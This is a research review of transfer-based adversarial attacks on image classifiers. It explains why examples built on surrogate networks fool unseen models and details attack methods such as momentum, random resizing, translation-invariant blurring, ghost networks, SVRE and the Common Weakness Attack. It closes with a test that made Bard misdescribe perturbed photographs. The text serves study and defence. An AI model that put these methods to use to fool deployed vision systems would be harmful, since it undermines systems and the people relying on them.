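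| Network and training | Unaltered images | One-step examples built on itself | Worst of 20 transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial (two fixed networks) | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial (three fixed networks) | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
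| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The last network's error rate was only about seven percentage points higher under the worst transferred attack than on unaltered images. Adding the third fixed network gave almost no benefit for Inception v3, so the gain came mainly from making the adversarial examples independently of the network being trained. The training did not help against iterated white-box attacks.

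Attacking the three held-out networks together was no stronger than attacking them one at a time. This is weak evidence against the ensemble attack, because the strongest of the five methods took a single step, and Liu and colleagues had found that combining networks made targeted transfer possible only over many steps. The iterated attacks in the test did not use momentum and transferred poorly. Similarly, a theorem in the paper limits the error caused by a future transfer attack only if that attack is not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training.

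The Inception-ResNet v2 won the competition's first development round with 95.3% accuracy, ahead of 69 other defences. The team then released it, so anyone could use it as a surrogate by the final round. In that round, where it served as the organisers' baseline, its accuracy was 77.3%, and 1.9% against the attack that worked best on it. Because attackers had access to the model, the drop in accuracy does not measure transfer alone.

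### The attacks that overcame the defence

The cleaner tests held the defended network out. Three studies built untargeted examples on several surrogates and tested them on the same three defended networks:

| Study and attack | Inception v3 (two fixed) | Inception v3 (three fixed) | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 2017: plain iterated | 18.6% | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| The same with momentum | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |
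| Xie and colleagues, 2018: momentum | 22.8% | 26.1% | 15.8% |
| The same with random resizing | 44.6% | 44.5% | 39.4% |
| Dong and colleagues, 2019: momentum and random resizing | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| The same with averaging over shifts | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

Scores can be safely compared only within a study. Momentum alone scored 50.5% on the first network in the 2019 study, which used four surrogates, but 37.6% in the 2017 study, which used six.

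In 2017, adding momentum roughly doubled the plain attack's success rate. The surrogates included the other two defended networks, so the attacker already had models closely related to the target. When Dong and colleagues limited the RMSD to 16 instead of limiting the change to each pixel value, the success rates rose to between 56% and 67%. Even with the limit raised to 48 per pixel value, targeted attacks produced the target label on fewer than 1% of images, compared with 11% to 18% for ordinary held-out networks.

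Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, applied random resizing and padding with probability one half at each step, and Zhao and colleagues later adopted these transformations. Like Dong and colleagues, they appealed to shared boundaries, hypothesising that networks trained on the same photographs have boundaries with a similar structure, so an example that survives small transformations lies in a region where other networks err too. They left testing this to future work.

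They also reported an average success rate of 73.0% against defences from the competition, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack. However, three of the six targets in that average were among the eight surrogates. On the other three, the averages work out to 51.4% and 35.7%, so the success rates were lower but the improvement was larger. The largest gain, from 45.7% to 69.8%, was against a defence that resizes and pads images at random, which is the same transformation the attack uses. The success rate against the winning denoiser was much lower, at 20.0%.

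The biggest jump came from Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. Their attack looks for one perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of an image. Shifts of up to 7 pixels each way give 15 × 15 = 225 copies, which would normally require 225 gradients. Because a small shift hardly changes a convolutional network's response, the researchers computed one gradient and averaged shifted versions of it. This amounts to blurring the gradient with a kernel W:

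xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))

Here ∗ means convolution, the sliding weighted sum that the networks use, and W gives less weight to larger shifts. The formula shows the version without momentum. The surrogates were four undefended networks. Across eight defences, including the competition's top three, the full attack had an average success rate of 82%.

A good part of this came from the ensemble. The same attack fooled the three defended networks in the table on about 60% of images when it used the best single surrogate, and on 78% to 85% when it used all four surrogates together.

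The researchers argued that defended networks rely on different parts of an image than ordinary ones do, so a perturbation must not depend too closely on the regions an ordinary surrogate uses. They illustrated this with maps of the regions that influenced each network's prediction. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that blurring the gradient makes the perturbation smoother and so more likely to survive the several defences that remove fine noise by compression or filtering. Berdibekov had already noted that smoothed examples from the best competition attacks could fool smoothing-based defences 50% to 60% of the time. Ensemble adversarial training does no filtering, but its one-step examples may have taught networks to resist mainly fine-grained noise. On either explanation, the defended networks' boundaries were already within the perturbation budget, but in directions that earlier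 attacks had seldom taken.

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, increased the number of surrogates without adding networks. If darkening an image barely changes a network's loss, the network combined with the darkening can serve as another model. They averaged the gradients over five copies of the image, with pixel values multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The average loss stayed nearly constant for factors from 0.1 to 1.3, so the darkest copy falls slightly outside that range. They also changed the momentum step to compute each gradient slightly ahead of the current image, in the accumulated direction. Combined with random resizing and shifts, the attack had an average success rate of 93.5% against networks with ensemble adversarial training.

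## 2018 to 2023: objections to the alignment explanation, and its rivals

The designers of many of these attacks assumed that different networks have similar decision boundaries, but seldom tested this. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) argued that similar boundaries could not fully explain transfer. Similarity is symmetric, but transfer often isn't, because examples built on network A may fool network B far more often than examples built on B fool A.

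### Transfer that favours one direction

Wu and colleagues compared six ImageNet networks from three families, using 5,000 images that every network classified correctly. Their attack took five steps and could change each pixel value by up to 15. These are the success rates for some of the pairs:

| Networks A and B | Built on A, tested on B | Built on B, tested on A |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 | 58.7% | 15.9% |
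| ResNet-101 and VGG-13 | 41.6% | 10.8% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-13 | 58.0% | 26.8% |
| ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 | 73.6% | 78.5% |
| VGG-13 and VGG-16 | 90.7% | 91.1% |

The paper's text compares 58.7% with 19.1% for the first pair, but the 19.1% comes from a one-step attack, so the gap is wider than these figures show.

The widest gaps all involve a VGG network. Examples built on the two VGG networks fooled the other four only 10.8% to 26.8% of the time. In 2016, by contrast, images built on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 about as often as images built on other ResNets, though with much larger distortion. The poor transfer from VGG may therefore depend on the attack as much as on the decision boundaries.

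The objection refutes the claim that similarity alone determines transfer rates, but it is compatible with the weaker 2016 claim that alignment partly explains transfer. The gap between two models' boundaries, like the inter-boundary distance from 2017, is the same in both directions, but the attacker has to move the input farther only when the target model's boundary is farther from it.

Zeng and colleagues measured a difference of this kind between Inception v3 and ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding windows across it. They measured the distance to each network's boundary as the largest change to any pixel value. Along each network's own gradient, the distances were about equal, at 26.3 for Inception v3 and 26.4 for ViT-B, but along random directions they were 66.4 and 83.3. A surrogate's gradient is nearly perpendicular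 to the target model's, so an attacker probably has to change an image more to fool ViT-B. With a momentum attack, examples built on ViT-B fooled Inception v3 45.4% of the time, while examples built on Inception v3 fooled ViT-B 17.5% of the time. The positions of the boundaries fit this asymmetry well, although a measure of similarity between them would not show it.

### Accuracy, size and rough gradients

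Wu and colleagues looked for properties of a surrogate that predict how well its adversarial examples transfer. When they attacked VGG-19 using surrogates with other architectures, the best surrogates had both low test error and few parameters.

The effect of accuracy fits the alignment explanation. Accurate classifiers all approximate the true division between classes, so their boundaries should be similar. On CIFAR-10, LeNet classified only 76.9% of test images correctly. Adversarial examples built on it fooled a ResNet 30.8% of the time, compared with 92.9% for examples built on a DenseNet. The ResNet's examples fooled LeNet only 24.9% of the time, so transfer between the two was poor in both directions, as one would expect if their boundaries differed.

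The researchers said they did not fully understand the effect of network size. They trained fully connected MNIST networks with zero, two, four and eight hidden layers. Examples built on the network with no hidden layers fooled the others 62.9% to 64.4% of the time, compared with 29.0% to 31.2% for examples built on the network with eight. These rates varied little with the target, so they reflect the surrogate more than how closely any two networks matched.

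A network with no hidden layers is a linear classifier. The paper reports a test accuracy above 98% for all four networks, which a linear classifier can hardly reach on MNIST. The best surrogate was therefore probably the least accurate one, and the rule about accuracy does not always hold.

Their proposed mechanism was roughness. The gradient of a trained network changes erratically over short distances, and these fluctuations differ between networks. Two networks might then share a broad slope in their losses, while each gradient mostly reflects its own network's local bumps. To recover the slope, the researchers averaged gradients over m noisy copies of the image:

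G(x) = (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇J(x + ξᵢ)

Each ξᵢ is random noise, here with a standard deviation of 15 on the 0 to 255 scale. For two pairs of ImageNet networks, the cosine between G and the target model's gradient rose steadily with the number of copies.

They then drew a map like those of 2016, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target. One axis followed the averaged gradient, and the other followed the ordinary gradient minus its component along the average. A small step along either axis changed ResNet-34's label. A small step along the average also changed DenseNet-121's label, but even a large step along the other axis did not. For that image, the two networks' boundaries were close in one adversarial direction and far apart in another. An attack that follows the ordinary gradient therefore uses part of its allowed perturbation on a direction that does not transfer.

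With 100 gradient computations for each method, averaging raised the transfer success rate of attacks crafted on DenseNet-121 against VGG-13 from 62.2% to 82.2%, and of attacks crafted on VGG-13 against DenseNet-121 from 24.1% to 49.2%. Roughness therefore accounts for many of the failures, but the asymmetry between the two directions remains.

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image also works with ensembles, because it cancels gradient components specific to one point, while combining surrogates cancels those specific to each network. In a targeted attack with a budget of 20, the researchers counted how often the target label was among VGG-16's five most probable labels. Averaging raised this rate from 8.1% to 29.7% with two surrogates and from 28.1% to 52.6% with four. Two surrogates with averaging thus did about as well as four without it, but required 20 times as many gradient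 computations per surrogate.

### Judging examples one at a time

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* answered the asymmetry objection by considering single examples rather than whole networks. An adversarial example for the surrogate transfers exactly when a boundary of the target model separates it from the original image. Attacks on networks A and B produce different points, so their success rates need not match. The same reply applies to the objection that networks with similar boundaries should give the same wrong label but often don't.

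The reply removes the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't restore alignment as an explanation, because the reply is true almost by definition, whether or not the boundaries are similar. It also doesn't help an attacker who cannot see the target model's boundary. An explanation would have to show why that boundary tends to lie on the near side of the example, or provide a way to predict when it will.

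The same paper argued that such prediction is practically impossible. Its first experiment gave the attacker every advantage except the target model's weights:

1. Train a convolutional network on MNIST as the surrogate.
2. Train 100 more networks as targets, with the same design and data but different random starting weights.
3. Build 100 adversarial examples for each of 1,000 images, using a search that travels along the surrogate's boundary and stops very close to it.
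4. Record the share of the targets that each example fools.

On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets, and 2% gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. With VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, the averages were 36% and 23%.

These low rates are partly a result of the search. If the surrogate's boundary and a target's boundary are equally likely to come first along a line, an example that has only just crossed the surrogate's boundary will fool the target half of the time, however close the boundaries are. The expected rate is below half because the search looks for directions in which the surrogate's boundary is unusually near. By this reasoning, 36% is compatible with fairly close boundaries, while 8% is low. An attacker who used the rest of a perturbation budget would fool the target more often in both cases, as experiments since 2013 had found.

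The researchers also trained two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights and built matching examples on each. The two examples in a pair had the same outcome 80% of the time for untargeted transfer and 82% for targeted transfer. Agreement fell to 27% and 14% when the researchers excluded examples that fooled no target. Transfer results from one surrogate are therefore a poor guide to the results from another.

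Still, "practically impossible" is too strong when the target is a network of the same design as the surrogate. On MNIST, the share of targets fooled had a standard deviation of 0.02 among examples built from the same image, but 0.18 across all examples, so some images are much easier to attack than others. An attacker could find them by testing examples on several spare networks. An ensemble attack does something similar when it searches for an image that several surrogates misclassify.

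This approach is less promising against a different kind of classifier. The paper's last experiment also withheld the target's learning algorithm, and tested the MNIST examples on 100 random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The average example fooled 74% of the forests. But the share of forests an example fooled correlated only weakly (0.24) with the share of networks it fooled, so tests on spare networks would have done little to predict which examples fooled the most forests.

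### Bounds from gradient similarity and smoothness

*TRS* (2021) proves two theorems that give upper and lower bounds on the probability of transfer between two networks, based on the networks' smoothness and the cosine between their gradients. A network is β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance the input moves. A smaller β therefore means a smoother network, and β = 0 means the loss is linear in the input.

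For a targeted attack, the upper bound is

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the networks' average losses on unaltered data, ℓ is the smallest loss that either network gives the target label on any original image, ε is the largest allowed length of the perturbation, B is the greatest length of a gradient, and S is the largest cosine between the two networks' gradients at any input. The bound applies only if the budget is small enough to keep the denominator positive. Its parts come from the following steps:

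1. The target label wins only if its loss falls below that of the correct label.
2. If the losses were linear, a perturbation of length ε could raise the correct label's loss by at most εB.
3. If two gradients meet at an angle θ, no direction has a cosine above cos(θ/2) with both. On at least one of the networks, the perturbation therefore lowers the target label's loss by at most εB · cos(θ/2). The square root in the formula is cos(θ/2) written in terms of S.
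4. Curvature can add at most βε² to these changes.
5. Transfer therefore requires at least one network to start with a loss on the correct label as large as the denominator. The chance of this is at most the average loss divided by the denominator, and adding the chances for the two networks gives the bound.

Perpendicular gradients don't prevent transfer, for the reason given in step 3. A direction halfway between two perpendicular gradients has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so one perturbation can still make good progress on both networks. The factor after εB falls only from 2 to 1.71 when the gradients are perpendicular rather than parallel.

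The roughness of the losses can affect the bound more than the angle between their gradients. For example, when ℓ is 8, εB is 2 and the average losses add up to 0.2, the bound for linear losses is 5.0% if the gradients are parallel and 4.4% if they are perpendicular. With perpendicular gradients and a βε² of 3, the bound rises to 12.6%.

If decision boundaries are not smooth, they can have perpendicular gradients and still share nearly all their adversarial examples. Suppose two boundaries are saw-tooth lines, and one rises at 45 degrees wherever the other falls at 45 degrees. They are perpendicular at almost every point, but with small enough teeth they can be arbitrarily close together.

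The lower bound has the form C − k√(1 − S′), where S′ is the smallest cosine between the gradients, so a higher cosine raises this bound too. Making the networks smoother increases C and reduces k, so it raises the lower bound while reducing the upper one. This narrows the range of possible transfer rates, but the theorems do not establish that smoothness by itself makes transfer rarer or more common. They guarantee low transfer only when the budget is small and the networks are smooth and accurate, with dissimilar gradients.

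The lower bound turns out to be of little practical use. For an attack that always fools the surrogate and networks that make no mistakes on unaltered images, it is

1 − (ε + c₁)/(ε + c₂) − (ε/(ε + c₂)) · √(2 − 2S′)

Here c₁ is a maximum over images for the surrogate, with a curvature term added, while c₂ is a minimum over images for the target, with the same term subtracted. If the surrogate and target are the same network, c₁ cannot be smaller than c₂, so the first fraction is at least 1 and the bound is zero or negative. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in this case, even though transfer is certain.

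Wu and colleagues had found that transfer became more common when they smoothed the gradient of an ordinary surrogate, which brought it closer to the target model's gradient. This is compatible with the defence in *TRS*, which trains several networks to be smooth while also pushing their gradients apart.

That defence adds training penalties for the absolute cosine between the networks' gradients and for the length of each gradient at the worst point near each training image. With only the cosine penalty, a CIFAR-10 ensemble correctly classified 56.1% of one-step white-box examples at a budget of 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale. It classified none correctly under a 50-step attack with half that budget. With both penalties, the figures were 44.2% and 50.5%. The first ensemble's failure against an attack with a smaller budget but more steps is a typical sign of gradient masking.

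This comparison does not isolate transfer, because shorter gradients also make each individual network harder to fool. A transfer test comes closer to isolating it. The attacker built examples on separate ensembles of three, five and eight ordinary networks, and made 18 attempts on each image. At a budget of 0.06, the ensemble trained with both penalties resisted attack on more than 25% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with less than 6% for every other defence in the study.

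### Gradients at the boundary

Nearly perpendicular gradients at the original image would be less puzzling if the networks' gradients aligned at their decision boundaries. Zeng and colleagues tested this in 2023. They moved an image in a random direction until Inception v3 changed its label, then repeatedly multiplied the length of the move by 0.6 until the original label returned. This left a point on the original label's side of the boundary, between 60% and 100% of the way to it. They computed Inception v3's gradient there, followed it to the target model's boundary, and compared it with the target's gradient at the point where they reached that boundary.

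The average cosines were as follows:

| Where the surrogate's gradient comes from | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| The original image | 0.016 | 0.0021 |
| One boundary point | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| The average over 20 boundary points | 0.023 | 0.0030 |

The gradients agree more at the boundary, but the angle between those of Inception v3 and Inception v4 shrinks only from about 89.1 to 88.7 degrees, so they are still nearly perpendicular. If two smooth boundaries coincided, the gradients at a shared point would both be perpendicular to the same surface and therefore parallel to each other. Cosines near 0.02 suggest that the boundaries are rough or do not coincide at such a fine scale. The measurement cannot distinguish these possibilities because the two gradients are taken at different points.

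Most of the increase came from averaging. A single boundary point raised the cosine for Inception v4 by 0.002, and averaging over 20 points raised it by another 0.005. The study did not compare 20 boundary points with 20 other points at similar distances, which would have been a fair test of the boundary's role. Wu and colleagues had already obtained a similar benefit by averaging over noisy copies of the image, without looking for a boundary.

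Even so, a small increase in the cosine can matter a lot. If losses were linear, raising it from 0.016 to 0.023 would reduce the distance to the target's boundary by about 30%. The measured distance to Inception v4's boundary fell by 47%. In a ten-step attack with momentum and a budget of 16, the share of examples that fooled Inception v4 rose from 50.6% to 88.9%. The gradients remained nearly perpendicular throughout, so the angle alone is a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer.

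### Features that networks share

Bounds on gradients do not explain why separately trained networks should have anything in common. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found a reason in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to match the label, meaning the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image.

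Useful features that fail the second test are called non-robust. A faint texture common in photographs of cats might be one. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, without favoring ears over texture. An attacker can then alter the texture and leave the ears unchanged.

A simple two-class example illustrates why training favours such features. Suppose a classifier uses two independent, normally distributed measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Used alone, the first would be right 84% of the time and the second 98%. The best classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, giving weights of 1 and 40. A typical member of the positive class scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the second measurement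 by 0.2 reduces the score by 8, to −3, and flips the label. Any method that learned these weights from enough data would have the same weakness.

Ilyas and colleagues tested their account by training networks on images that look mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the image as a cat. People still see a dog.
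3. Label the altered image "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images, then test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, it would have learned nothing that helped it recognise real cats.

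In a harder test, they chose the new label by a fixed rule, so that all images of a given class received the same wrong label. A network that learned what people see in these images would apply the rule to real photographs and get nearly all of them wrong. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, accuracy was 87.9% in the easier test and 64.4% in the harder one.

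Some of this accuracy may come from faint traces of robust features in the perturbations. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. The accuracy in the version with a fixed rule is harder to explain this way, because the visible content there points consistently to the wrong class.

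To connect the experiment with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. An architecture that learned more from these images presumably relies on features similar to the ResNet-50's. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. Shared features would produce this pattern, but there are only five data points, one of which is ResNet-50 itself. Some architectures may also learn better from strange training data for reasons other than shared features.

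Some adversarial examples do not exploit useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fooled only the network they were built on, and networks trained on them did not become good classifiers. This supports the link between useful features and transfer, since the examples that failed to transfer also carried nothing useful about the classes. The hole in VGG-16's region on the 2016 map could likewise be a flaw specific to that network.

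Shared features are more an explanation of alignment than a rival to it. If two networks rely on the same fragile feature, a perturbation that reverses it pushes an image towards the boundaries of both. Their boundaries should therefore lie close together along that direction, but not necessarily along directions that only one network uses. The account does conflict with the stronger idea that accurate networks have nearly identical boundaries everywhere. In the XOR example of 2017, two accurate models used different fragile features and did not share adversarial examples.

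It also allows attacks to transfer better in one direction than the other. Suppose network A relies on one fragile feature, while B relies on that feature and several others. An attack on A reverses the shared feature, but B may still get the label right from its other features. An attack that reverses all of B's features will also fool A, because it reverses the only feature A uses.

The simple two-class model does not fully fit ImageNet, because two learners that found the same weights would have parallel gradients, whereas the gradients of ImageNet networks are nearly perpendicular. Explaining this difference requires adding something like the roughness that Wu and colleagues proposed. The shared features would then contribute a small common component to the gradients, alongside much larger fluctuations.

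### How far decision regions repeat

If the data determine which features networks learn, networks trained on the same data should divide the space near real images in similar ways. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). Their reproducibility score, like the measure in the 2024 comparison of training stages, is the share of points on a plane through three random training images that two networks label the same, averaged over such planes.

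These are the scores for networks of the same architecture trained with different random starting weights:

| Architecture | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Test accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |

Sharpness-aware training favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. MLP-Mixer, which processes image patches with fully connected layers, was more accurate than the vision transformer but less consistent from one run to the next, so accuracy alone does not produce similar decision regions across runs.

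Convolutional networks had very similar decision regions, even across designs as different as VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. Vision transformers, MLP-Mixer and fully connected networks differed substantially from convolutional networks and from one another. On one plane through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, both the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. The five networks of 2016 were all convolutional, so the boundaries on their maps may have aligned better than those of a more varied set would have.

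Training one network on another's outputs also makes their decision regions more similar. In nearly every comparison by Somepalli and colleagues, a student network trained on a teacher's outputs agreed with the teacher more than a network of the same architecture with ordinary training did. The surrogates that Papernot's group had trained on a hosted model's labels probably benefited from the same effect.

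Wider convolutional networks tended to have decision regions that were more similar from one training run to the next. But when ResNet-18s of different widths were trained with 20% of the labels deliberately wrong, the regions broke into many small pieces at about the width where the network could only just fit its training data, and those pieces changed from run to run. Agreement between runs was much higher for very narrow and very wide networks. This complicates the finding that attacks made on smaller surrogates transfer better, since a larger network can have boundaries that are more typical of its kind and still be a worse surrogate.

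Far from real images, the regions become large and simple, and architectures choose different labels for them. In the published examples, DenseNet labelled every image of random pixels "bird", while the vision transformer labelled them "frog" or "automobile". To explain this uniformity, the researchers offered a theorem that a network whose output varies slowly enough must give nearly the same output to most random images. But the output of networks that have adversarial examples varies too quickly for the theorem to explain the uniform regions. If a change of length 0.25 can halve a network's confidence in a CIFAR-10 image, the theorem's lower limit on the share of random images whose output lies within 0.1 of the median is negative, so it places no constraint on that share.

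Planes through real images seldom contain the directions an attacker would choose, and results for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 suggest that this matters. Two training runs agreed on 81% of the points on such planes, but in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, examples just across one VGG-19's boundary fooled other VGG-19s only 36% of the time.

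## 2020 to 2025: treating the attack as a learning problem

Many attacks from this period rest on an analogy with training, and not on a claim about decision boundaries. Training adjusts a network's weights until the network does well on a set of training images, in the hope that it will also do well on new ones. An ensemble attack adjusts an image's pixel values until the image fools a set of surrogates, in the hope that it will also fool new models. Lin and colleagues spelled out the correspondence in 2019, building on a remark by Dong and colleagues:

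| Training a classifier | Building an adversarial example |
|---|---|
| Weights | Pixel values |
| Training images | Surrogate models |
| Test images | Unseen target models |
| Generalisation | Transfer |
| Data augmentation (altered copies of training images) | Model augmentation (extra surrogates derived from one network) |

On this view, an adversarial example that fools only its surrogates has overfitted them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, ran a plain iterated attack on four ordinary ImageNet networks. It fooled each of the four on at least 99.6% of images, but fooled three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training on an average of 22.4%. They also found that an ensemble attack with momentum fooled unseen models less often as it took more steps, just as a network trained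 for too long can get worse on new images.

Under this analogy, the usual ensemble is also a very small training set. An attacker who uses four surrogates fits 150,528 pixel values to four training examples, and only the perturbation budget prevents a closer fit.

### Many variants of one network

The standard cure for overfitting is more data, but training new ImageNet networks is expensive. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, instead made many variants of one trained network by disturbing its internal calculations at random. They called the variants ghost networks because nobody has to train or store them. The disturbance depended on the design:

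- In Inception v3 and v4, they set a random share Λ of the values passing between layers to zero and divided the rest by 1 − Λ, which keeps the average the same.
- In networks with residual blocks, such as ResNets, each block adds its result to a copy of its input. They multiplied that copy by a random number between 1 − Λ and 1 + Λ.

A larger Λ makes the ghost networks more varied but less accurate. For each network, the researchers chose a Λ that lowered accuracy by about 10%. These values ranged from 0.006 for Inception v3 to 0.22 for ResNet-50.

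The attack uses a new ghost at every step, so it takes no more computation than an attack on the original network. Training usually works the same way, computing each update from a small random sample of the data. Sangxia Huang had also changed surrogates from step to step in the 2017 competition, but used separately trained networks.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 images with a budget of 8 and ten steps with momentum. These are the average success rates on unseen networks:

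| Surrogates | Relative cost | Made from ResNet-50 | Made from Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original network | 1 | 29.4% | 13.7% |
| One ghost, the same at every step | 1 | 17.4% | 5.6% |
| One new ghost at each step | 1 | 39.4% | 17.6% |
| Ten ghosts, the same at every step | 10 | 44.5% | 17.9% |
| Ten new ghosts at each step | 10 | 50.6% | 28.3% |

A single ghost is a much worse surrogate than the original network, so the gain must come from the variety among ghosts. For Inception v3, attacking a different ghost at each step worked about as well as attacking the same ten ghosts at every step, with a tenth of the computation.

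With the same amount of computation, an attack on 30 ghosts of one network succeeded 52.5% of the time, compared with 46.8% for an attack on three separately trained networks. Spreading the 30 ghosts over three networks raised the rate only to 54.3%. But all nine networks in the study were ResNets, Inception networks or a cross between them. When the target is a transformer, attacking variants of one convolutional network may be a poor substitute for attacking another transformer.

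### Correcting for differences between surrogates

Xiong and colleagues worked on how to use a small ensemble better. They measured very low cosines between surrogates' gradients and argued that an attack which simply averages them overfits the ensemble as a whole. Their method, SVRE, adapts a training technique called stochastic variance reduction. Each step of the attack includes an inner loop:

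1. Compute the ensemble's average gradient, ḡ, at the current image x.
2. Make a temporary copy of the image, x̃.
3. Pick one surrogate k at random and compute g̃ = ∇Jₖ(x̃) − (∇Jₖ(x) − ḡ).
4. Add g̃ to a running total, and move the copy along the sign of that total.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, four times for each surrogate in the ensemble.
6. Discard the copy, and use the running total to update the real image.

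The bracketed term in step 3 is surrogate k's gradient at x minus the average gradient there. Subtracting it removes what is specific to that surrogate. While the copy is still at x, g̃ equals ḡ whichever surrogate the attack picks.

To measure the equivalent of test performance, the researchers held out each of four ordinary networks in turn, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16. SVRE raised the plain iterated attack's average success rate on the held-out network from 62.8% to 79.0%, and the momentum version's from 84.1% to 93.6%. On the three defended networks, the rate with momentum rose from 44.0% to 54.2%. Success on the surrogates, which corresponds to training performance, hardly changed and stayed above 99%.

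With four surrogates, each step takes 36 gradient computations instead of 4. The extra computation alone does not explain the gain, because the ordinary attack got worse with more steps.

Still, variance is an odd explanation. In training, variance reduction removes the noise that comes from using a random sample of the data. An attack that averages every surrogate at every step has no such noise to remove. Rearranging the formula gives

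g̃ = ḡ + (∇Jₖ(x̃) − ∇Jₖ(x))

so the inner loop estimates how the average gradient will change as the attack proceeds. SVRE may therefore work mainly by looking ahead and averaging over nearby points, as some earlier attacks on single surrogates had done. This would explain why it added only three points, from 94.4% to 97.4%, to an attack that already used random resizing, shifts and darkened copies, although that attack had little room left to improve.

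### Flat regions and nearby optima

*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* used an approximation of the loss to ask what kind of image should transfer. Let pᵢ be the point nearest to image x at which an attack on model i works best. If the attacker wants a low loss, the loss of model i at x is roughly

L(pᵢ) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)

where Hᵢ, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. In one dimension, the second term is half the curvature times the squared distance. With a curvature of 4 and a distance of 3, it comes to 18. Halving the curvature reduces it to 9, and halving the distance reduces it to 4.5.

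A transferable image should therefore lie in a flat region and close to every model's optimum. The paper calls such a point a common weakness. Its Common Weakness Attack looks for one by repeating these steps:

1. Move the image slightly in the direction that makes the attack on the ensemble worse.
2. From there, take a small step along each surrogate's own gradient in turn.
3. Add the total displacement to a momentum term, and use that to update the original image.

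The first step, a version of the sharpness-aware method used in training, favours flat regions because the attack has to work from a nearby point chosen to be unfavourable. The second step favours points where the surrogates' gradients point in similar directions. With two surrogates, the attack moves along one gradient before computing the other. Averaged over both orders, this adds a small movement in the direction that increases the dot product of the two gradients. Because the attack scales each gradient to the same length, this in effect increases the cosine of the angle between them.

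The surrogates were four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks (a ResNet and an XCiT transformer), and the attack was tested on 31 target models. On the strongest defended models, it succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than a momentum attack on averaged logits. Each step takes twice as much computation, but the attack still did better than the others when it took only five steps.

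The method's search for flat regions helped about equally whether or not a surrogate resembled the target, but its search for agreement helped most when one did, raising success on the transformer ViT-B/16 by nearly 30 points. According to the paper, an ordinary average lets the other surrogates outweigh the one that resembles the target. The attack makes better use of such a surrogate, but these are rare and the attacker still needs to have one.

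A test on Google's chatbot Bard was less conclusive. The surrogates were the image-processing parts of three other models, and the perturbation budget was 32. Adding the Common Weakness method to an existing attack raised the share of photographs that Bard misdescribed from 20% to 28%. The test used only 100 photographs, so chance could account for the difference.

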